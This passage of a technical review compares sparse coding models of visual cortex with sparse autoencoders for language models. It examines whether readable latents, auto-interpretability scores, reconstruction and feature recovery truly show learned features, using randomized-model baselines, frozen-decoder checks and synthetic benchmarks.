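They then compared the connections among the units with those among neurons in mouse V1. Two mouse neurons, for instance, are more likely to connect if they prefer the same orientation, and neurons tuned to a direction of motion tend to connect with others tuned to the same or the opposite direction. The wiring score is the average correlation between such patterns in the model and in the mouse. The researchers also used each network's activity to predict how mouse neurons respond to films.

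| Goal of the network | Wiring score | Response prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next frame | 0.68 | 0.242 |
| Removing noise | 0.49 | 0.222 |
| Filling in missing parts | 0.48 | 0.187 |
| Sparse reproduction | 0.25 | 0.206 |

The difference between prediction and noise removal in the last column could be due to chance, so response prediction barely separates them. The wiring scores are further apart. The score also depended on how far ahead the network had to predict. In a version trained on faster film, the score rose from the present frame to a peak at 33 milliseconds and then declined. Removing connections between similarly tuned units harmed the network's predictions more than removing connections between units with very different tuning, so the mouse-like connections helped the network predict.

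Because the networks shared an architecture, the differences between them must come from their goals. Most comparisons of published models lack this control. But three of the four goals concern only the current frame and do little to make a network represent motion. In mouse V1, 39% of neurons are selective for direction. The figure was 57% in the predictive network and far lower in the others. The test may therefore favour goals that involve time, and it included no other goal of that kind, such as slowness. The predictive network also had a sparseness penalty on its connections, and its receptive fields resembled Gabor filters only when that penalty had the right strength. With a stronger penalty, they looked like the round receptive fields of the retina.

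Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two scores and concluded that a model can predict responses without capturing how the cortex is organized. But with only four networks, their correlation of 0.60 could not have reached significance. VGG-19, a network trained on labelled photographs, is stronger evidence for their conclusion. It has no connections within a layer and so cannot reproduce the wiring, yet it predicted the mouse responses better than any of the four, with a score of 0.296.

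Neurons' responses also vary from one showing of an image to the next, and a picture of a filter doesn't show this variation. Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025), in *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, developed a theory in which a neuron's fluctuations reflect uncertainty about what the image contains. They extended an existing model of image statistics to predict how the fluctuations of pairs of neurons should be related, and compared the predictions with data from macaque V1. Two theories with identical filters can differ in their predictions about these fluctuations, because one may treat the response as a single best estimate and the other as a sample from many possible estimates.

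The most direct test of sparse coding is still whether V1 is sparse. Tang and colleagues had called its population codes super-sparse, but *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) reviews contrary evidence and describes visual neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse. Under natural stimulation, single V1 neurons are only moderately selective and differ widely from their neighbours. Complex cells respond to a large fraction of natural images. The spike counts roughly follow an exponential distribution, which can carry the most information for a given average firing rate.

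That last finding suggests another goal for V1, which is to convey as much information as possible with a limited number of spikes. But an exponential distribution is also heavy-tailed. Its most common value is zero, and its kurtosis is 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. A researcher who expected sparseness could therefore take the same spike counts as confirmation, as earlier researchers did with the shape of the filters.

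## Sparse autoencoder features found in untrained language models

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer updates these vectors, and the model uses the final layer's vectors to predict the next token. To apply a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save the activation vectors from one layer, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct them. The vectors take the place of the image patches in sparse coding. Researchers cannot draw a latent as an image the way they can draw a filter, so they interpret it by reading the passages that activate it most.

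In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer language model with 512 neurons, many of which were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time, and sparse coding can separate the concepts under the same condition. Bricken and his colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and many of the latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons. For example, one responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

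### Why readable latents counted as evidence

The autoencoder's objective contains only reconstruction error and sparseness, and neither favours latents that make sense to people. When the latents do make sense, it is natural to conclude that the method has found the units the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number, like the test loss in ordinary machine learning, that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory. They trusted human judgement most. One of them scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, and the median was 12 out of 14 for the latents and 0 for the neurons.

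Sparse autoencoder results invited the same inference as Olshausen and Field's result. In both cases, a sparse objective produced units that people recognized, as concepts in the autoencoders and as simple cells in the earlier work, and people credited the method. As with the Gabor filters, how strongly the match supports the method depends on the likelihood ratio, and so on how often readable latents would appear if the autoencoder had not recovered anything the model had learned. One can estimate this by replacing the model's weights with random ones and repeating the analysis.

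Bricken and his colleagues recognized that a readable latent might reflect a pattern in the text rather than anything the model does with it, since a model's activations depend on both. They found similar latents in a second model trained from a different random start. Each model had an Arabic latent, for example, and the activity of the two had a correlation of 0.91. But both models had learned from the same text, so a latent that reflected only the text would probably have appeared in both.

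### How auto-interpretability scoring works

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to read. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to have language models describe neurons and score the descriptions, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) soon applied it to latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version with three steps:

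1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model only the description and test how well it can predict the latent's activity in other passages.

The test in the third step can take several forms. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the scoring model estimates the latent's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and true activity. In detection, the scoring model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the scoring model predicts whether those tokens activate the latent. If the description is "the word *papers*", the scoring model should accept "She handed in both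 <<papers>> on Friday" and reject "She handed in both papers on <<Friday>>".

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, can summarize the answers. It is the probability that the scoring model rates a randomly chosen correct example higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

When Paulo and his co-authors asked people to rate the descriptions, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing also cost about a fifth as much as the cheaper form of simulation. But the researchers warned that a description can score well on fuzzing if it identifies the right tokens, even if it is wrong about the contexts in which the latent is active. In the example above, the scoring model only has to check whether the marked word is "papers".

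Fuzzing scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reworded the descriptions of latents and scored them again. Only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores came from lasting differences between latents, compared with more than 80% for detection. They advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Average scores over many latents were much steadier, so fuzzing is safer for comparing whole autoencoders than for choosing individual latents.

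### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

To see how much the text alone contributed, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the weight values but destroys whatever the model has learned. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

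The automated scores did not support this conclusion at first. The median simulation score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Later work has sometimes cited the experiment as a case in which auto-interpretability scores distinguished the two models, but they did so only after Bricken and his co-authors separated out the single-token latents. They counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activity in all 20 of its top examples. Among the remaining latents, those of the trained model scored higher, while those of the shuffled model scored about as low as ordinary neurons.

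An overall score can hide such a difference because it depends on the mix of latents. Suppose single-token latents score 0.9 in both models, while the others score 0.5 in the trained model and 0.2 in the shuffled one. If single-token latents make up 10% of the trained model's latents and 60% of the shuffled model's, the averages are 0.54 and 0.62. The shuffled model has the higher average even though its latents are no easier to explain than the trained model's in either group.

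Two other measures did favour the trained model. Human scoring did so partly because the scorer also considered whether a latent's effect on the model's predictions made sense. An automated test assessed the same effect by having a language model use the latent's description to guess which tokens the latent made more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled model. Random weights could hardly give any other result. The autoencoder learns only from the activations, not from how later parts of the model use them, so success on this test is evidence about the model and not just about the text.

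### Trained and randomized Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They compared five versions of each model, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights or in their embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

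| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Step-0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Gaussian noise, likewise |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Gaussian noise, likewise | learned |
| Control | learned | a new random vector every time a token occurs |

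Heap and his co-authors trained a separate autoencoder for every layer in the smallest models and every fourth layer in the largest. Each autoencoder learned from 100 million tokens of web text. It had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and it kept only the 32 largest activities for each token. For every autoencoder, they drew 100 latents at random, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write and test descriptions of them, and reported mainly the fuzzing scores.

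In the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained version and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Detection gave similar results. The randomized versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but their gap with the trained version narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. The randomized versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction.

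The control kept everything the model had learned but removed any consistent link between a token and its vector. The randomized versions kept that link but not the learned weights, and they scored well. High scores therefore required each token to enter the model as the same vector every time. In the larger models, the learned weights added little to the scores.

Heap and his co-authors repeated the comparison on two of the models with more training data, a billion tokens, and got similar results. On another model, they varied the number of latents and the number allowed to be active. They also tried a very small autoencoder on the model with a billion parameters, with only twice as many latents as entries in the activation vector and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the full-sized autoencoders did, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar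 to theirs. Evidently, an autoencoder can score high even when it reconstructs activations poorly or is trained on an untrained model.

### Latents tied to a single token

Heap and his co-authors had expected the randomized models to give simpler latents, and a measure of how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens showed that they did. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activity, in its top examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

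$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In the control, the entropy was high throughout because latents had nothing consistent to respond to.

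Two latents from the largest model show what low entropy means. One, from the step-0 version, was most active on the word "trainers", whether it referred to coaches at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a fully re-randomized version, responded to "Stark" in the name of a city, a lighting company and a film character. The describing model wrongly summarized this latent as responding to nouns for people or organizations with authority over something. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* notes more generally that such scores are hard to separate from the quality of the description, so a low score need not mean that a latent has no clear meaning.

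The trained model also had single-token latents, including one for "Security" in its first layer. But plotting each latent's entropy against its fuzzing score showed a difference between the models. In the randomized versions, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to score. This trend was weaker in the trained model, which also had latents that responded to many tokens and still scored well. The instability that van der Ben and colleagues found makes the position of any one latent in this plot uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, because the scoring was equally noisy for all of them.

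Several interpretability researchers had suspected this when an early version of the paper appeared. On the online forum LessWrong, one pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to score, since "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. Another blamed the scoring method and was willing to bet that latents from random networks would be of much lower quality. The entropy results support both researchers and confirm that the usual average score does not capture this difference in quality.

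### Does a random network preserve structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues considered two reasons why an autoencoder might find sparse structure in a random network. The structure could already be in the text and survive the random layers, or the random layers could create it.

Survival is easy to show for a single layer without a nonlinearity. Suppose the input $\mathbf{x}$ is a mixture of sparse, heavy-tailed sources $\mathbf{z}$, with a little noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ added:

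$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

which is another mixture of the same sources. Only the directions and the noise have changed. In a language model, the sources might be as simple as the identities of the tokens.

Nonlinear layers are harder to analyse, so Heap and his co-authors used simulations. In one, they compressed three sparse sources into two dimensions, where the data points formed the arms of a star. When they passed the points through a small random network, the arms remained and fewer points lay between them, so the network seemed to have sharpened the structure.

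A larger simulation used 512 sources in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Heap and his co-authors trained autoencoders on these data, on Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, and on the outputs of a random network given each dataset. The original structured data allowed a much sparser code than the noise at the same accuracy, but this difference nearly disappeared after both had passed through the network. A random network can therefore produce activations that suit a sparse autoencoder even when its input has no sparse structure. Vectors representing real words also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random network.

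Heap and his co-authors found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them, but the two may explain different results. Structure that a network creates from noise could account for accurate reconstruction with few active latents, but not for readable latents. A latent is readable only if the passages that activate it have something in common, and structure created from noise has no connection to the text. Preservation is therefore the more likely explanation for the auto-interpretability scores, and it fits the single-token latents and the failure of the control.

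### Chess and Othello models

In board games, researchers can specify in advance what a good set of latents should represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two eight-layer models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, so to predict legal moves they have to keep track of where the pieces are. Earlier work had shown that simple classifiers could recover the board position from their activations.

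Karvonen and his co-authors listed every possible fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", which for chess gives 64 squares times 12 kinds of piece, or 768 facts. They then defined two measures:

- **Coverage** takes the latent that best detects each fact and averages the results. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects.
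- **Board reconstruction** first uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right about some fact at least 95% of the time. It then tests how well they recover whole positions in another 1,000 games, again by the F1 score.

The baselines were autoencoders trained on models with random weights, and linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples of each fact. The table gives the best score for each method.

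| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random chess model's coverage of 0.11 is only slightly above what a latent could score without containing any information about the board. A chessboard never holds more than 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 768 facts, or about 4%, are true at once. A latent that was always active would therefore get an average F1 score of up to 0.08.

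Heap and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their own to the data. Any particular concept in language, such as "serendipitous", comes up rarely, so sparse patterns tend to correspond to meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

The measures also differ, and this may matter more. A piece's position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that follows one token carries little information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that many of their latents reflected surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens. These latents earn little credit on the two chess measures but full credit on fuzzing. The chess results are therefore compatible with those from Pythia, and they suggest that a test can separate trained from random models if it measures something the model has to compute.

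Linear probes recovered nearly all of the board position from the trained models' activations, but the best autoencoder latents for individual facts reached only about half of the probes' score.

### Could the autoencoder be right about a random network?

An untrained network still transforms its input. Heap et al. suggest that it may preserve or amplify the sparse structure of the text, in which case an autoencoder that finds this structure has described the network correctly. The activation vectors for the word "trainers" do share a direction, so the latent for that word captures a real pattern.

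This is a good defence of the autoencoder. The online discussion had compared the result to a well-known brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. The comparison is unfair to the method because the salmon's activity was a statistical accident that a proper correction removed, whereas the single-token latents are real patterns that anyone could find again with new text.

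The defence does not justify inferring learned computation from readable latents. If an autoencoder describes whatever is in the activations, and a random network's activations already contain readable patterns, then finding such patterns in a trained network does not show that training put them there. Similarly, image classifiers trained on random labels learned first layers much like those of normally trained classifiers. In both cases, the analysis can be accurate and still reveal more about the data than about what the network has learned to do with them.

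Randomizing the language model also does not show how much the autoencoder's own training contributes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examined this by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values instead.

Whether a latent belongs to the model's learned computation depends on how the rest of the model uses it. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, their model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Removing the "trainers" latent from a random network would also change its output, but the network's predictions are already useless, so the latent does not help it predict text.

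## Sparse autoencoders with random parts, and what better evidence looks like

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. If an autoencoder with random parts scores as well as an ordinary one, a high score is poor evidence that training has found the features the language model uses. They also tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the true features.

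### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and his co-authors drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation vector was the sum of about 20 features, each multiplied by a random positive strength. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and aimed for 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data. There were four designs:

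- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activities for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activities across a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka makes nested groups of latents reconstruct the input on their own, which pushes general features into the smallest group.

They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a constant guess. To measure recovery, they took the cosine between each true feature and the nearest decoder vector. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

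When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all the features. The other three designs had learned different directions that reconstructed the data fairly well.

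In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest in 1 in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%, so an autoencoder gains very little reconstruction accuracy by learning the rest.

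The test is hard in one respect, because features are easy to confuse. There are so many directions in 100 dimensions that a feature's closest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with it. But the features were independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make the task harder.

### Three baselines with random parts

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

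- The frozen decoder has random decoder vectors that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder vectors, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random decoder vectors and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

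They trained all of these with 73,728 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using 500 million tokens of text. Besides explained variance, they used three scores. They measured interpretability as the share of correct answers in detection scoring on 200 latents, where guessing gives 0.5.

Sparse probing takes a concept, such as a profession or a positive review, and finds the latent whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept. It then tests how accurately that latent classifies new examples. A second version uses the best five latents.

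Causal editing tests whether changing some latents changes one fact and leaves others alone. One edit replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about its inhabitants with "French". The score averages how well the edits change the target fact and how well they preserve the others.

The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK in layer 12, with 160 latents active at a time.

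| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

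### How close the match is

The paper's abstract states that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability, probing and causal editing. Its probing figure (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder, while its editing figure (0.73 against 0.72) comes from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder is the best of the three baselines at reconstruction and editing, but has the lowest score in the table for probing with five latents.

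The fully frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction. With JumpReLU, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the one with a frozen encoder explained 60%, compared with 85% for the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons, covering two designs, a total of three layers from two language models, and five kinds of frozen autoencoder. The trained autoencoder was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21, and on causal editing in 20, even though each average came from only three runs.

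The causal editing scores also make the frozen decoder look closer to the trained autoencoder than it is. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the target fact but preserve all the others. The trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that level, and the frozen decoder 0.05 above it. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there are weak evidence that they work as well. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing.

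#### What a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The closest matches in interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. At the limit of its constraint, a decoder vector of length 1 has the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it, also of length 1. The squared length is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, so training can choose up to 36% of it.

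Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance that any decoder vector could line up with a given feature, to within the allowed cosine, is below $10^{-315}$. They inferred that the soft-frozen decoder must succeed without learning meaningful directions. But a vector can be useful without lining up that closely. A soft-frozen decoder vector can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

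Their own check with tighter limits shows how much the learned part contributes. In the table below, every decoder starts from uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder in the earlier table instead had directions sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which improved its reconstruction.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Share of squared length that can be learned | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
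|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing get only slightly worse when the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. The change between the first two rows is larger. Letting the decoder learn a tenth of its squared length closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance and 75% of the gap in causal editing.

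Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when the latents are active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines still train all of the encoder's roughly 170 million weights, so the frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for these two scores. It has the lowest single-latent probing score in the main comparison.

#### The conclusions that hold

The synthetic test shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well and still miss most of the true features. The soft-frozen results show that a latent can be readable and useful for editing even if its decoder vector points mostly in a random direction. So neither good reconstruction nor a readable, useful latent is good evidence that a decoder vector is one of the model's own features. The results do not show that ordinary autoencoders are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their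 findings a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the frozen baselines alongside any new design and comparing the two on each score separately, much as Saxe and colleagues had recommended for image networks with random weights.

A trained autoencoder is hardest to distinguish from a frozen decoder on single-latent probing, perhaps partly because the test is noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard tests five times on the same autoencoder. On single-latent probing, two scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, more than the 0.03 gap between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 reduced this threshold to 0.004, so it might separate them. Two other tests in the same collection had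 a worse problem, since their scores could fall as an autoencoder trained.

### Recovery in more realistic artificial data

Artificial data can directly test whether a method recovers the true features, and Olshausen and Field used it this way for sparse coding. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test meant to resemble language model activations, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Most belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The features are less crowded than in the 100-dimensional test, and nearest neighbours typically have a cosine of 0.15.

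They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because they expect autoencoders for real language models to be too small as well. They then matched each latent to the nearest true feature and checked whether the two were active at the same times. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the autoencoders failed to extract some of the information about the features that was present in the activations.

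Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. A design called matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained even more variance but recovered the features less well.

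Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, TopK recovered features best (an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between true features and their nearest latents) and Matryoshka did worst (0.31). The designs that explained more variance at this setting also recovered features better, which suggests that reconstruction quality sometimes indicates recovery. Korznikov and colleagues used different training settings and a different measure of recovery, so the best design remains uncertain.

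All these tests assume that features are fixed directions that add together, which favours the autoencoder. An autoencoder that fails them is therefore unlikely to do better on a real model, but passing shows only that an autoencoder can find such features where they exist.

### Agreement between random starts

If training finds the features a model uses, two autoencoders that start from different random weights should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine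 similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Shared latents had higher interpretability scores on average, but many unshared ones were also interpretable. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations, but that researchers should not treat its latents as a complete list of features "truly used" by the model.

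The shared latents also limit how random an ordinary decoder can be. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that after 5% of training, when reconstruction was already close to its final level, most decoder vectors were still near their random starts. Suppose two vectors with unrelated starts each keep a cosine of $c$ with their own start, and everything else they learn is identical. The cosine between them is then about $1-c^2$, which is 0.36 at the soft-frozen limit of $c = 0.8$. For the two vectors to reach a cosine of 0.7 with each other, $c$ has to be below about 0.55. Latents that reappear across random starts must therefore have moved much farther from those starts than the soft-frozen decoder allows.

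In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 TopK autoencoders, trained on one layer of GPT-2, latent by latent. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable latents harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often.

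They also repeated the training on a randomly initialized GPT-2. The share of stable latents collapsed, but the latents could still get high interpretability scores. Agreement between random starts therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, while auto-interpretability did not.

Agreement between runs is limited evidence. Principal components analysis gives the same leading components every time, and nobody takes this as proof that V1 computes them. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, autoencoders with the older sparseness penalty had fewer than 1% unstable latents, but they explained less variance than TopK autoencoders at comparable sparsity. Disagreement between runs can also be harmless. The unstable latents of different runs spanned much the same subspace, so the runs may have described the same part of the activations with different axes. Similarly, when several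 principal components of photographs have equal variance, different sets of axes can describe the same subspace.

### Comparison with simple methods

Researchers might show that latents are useful by using them for something that simpler methods do badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had run on the front page. They trained classifiers on the latents of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and compared them with logistic regression and four other standard methods trained directly on the model's activations. The classifiers based on latents beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

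The choice of baseline made a large difference. An earlier report had found that latents did slightly better when a classifier could use their activity over a whole passage instead of only at the last token. On a sample of 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that using the whole passage raised the latents' success rate to 19.6%. When they let the standard methods use the whole passage too, the latents' rate fell to 8.7%.

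Some apparent discoveries also did not require an autoencoder. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent distinguished the two fairly well but responded mainly to full stops. This exposed a flaw in the data, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. Logistic regression relied on punctuation too. However, on examples with wrong labels, a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences outperformed logistic regression trained on the same faulty data.

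These results count against the practical value of latents more than against their accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might help a classifier only slightly, because logistic regression can use any linear combination of the activations.

### Causal effects beyond a random baseline

If a latent corresponds to something the model uses, changing it should affect the model's output predictably. But changing almost any active latent has some effect, so that effect has to be compared with the effect of changing other latents. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes such a test on multiple-choice questions. It measures how much changing each latent shifts the margin between the model's answers, and compares the results for selected latents with those for randomly chosen active ones.

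Across two prompt positions combined, the selected latents had larger effects than the random ones, but the difference shrank after adjustment for the size of the change and for context. A difference of 0.049 (interval 0.014 to 0.084) remained at one of the two positions, with no clear difference at the other or in the combined data. At a third position, the random latents had larger effects. Some latents therefore do have more influence than chance would give, but a researcher who had tested only the selected latents would have overestimated their influence.

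Changing a latent can have a real effect that is more complicated than the latent's label suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that changing a single latent rarely moves the model's output along one stable direction. The effects usually spread over several directions, and they seem to depend on the prompt for latents involved in operations such as copying a word from it.

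### Where the comparison with vision breaks down

Physiologists can test a model's filters against an independent standard, recordings from V1 cells. Standard sparse coding fails this test when it produces too few round receptive fields. Researchers have no agreed list of a language model's true features, so they judge latents by how readable or useful they are. They can list what a model needs to track in a board game, but not in ordinary text.

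The claims also differ in kind. Sparse coding is a theory about the goal of V1, so it is false if V1 has some other goal. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder assume only that the language model's activations are sums of a few features at a time, which could be true whatever the model's training rewarded.

Language models allow experiments that no physiologist can do. Researchers can record every activation, repeat an input exactly, set any activation to any value and measure how the output changes. They can also randomize the model or the autoencoder to measure how often a method gives impressive results when little or nothing has been learned. The nearest equivalent for V1 is raising kittens in goggles, which changes what the cortex learns from but not how it learns.
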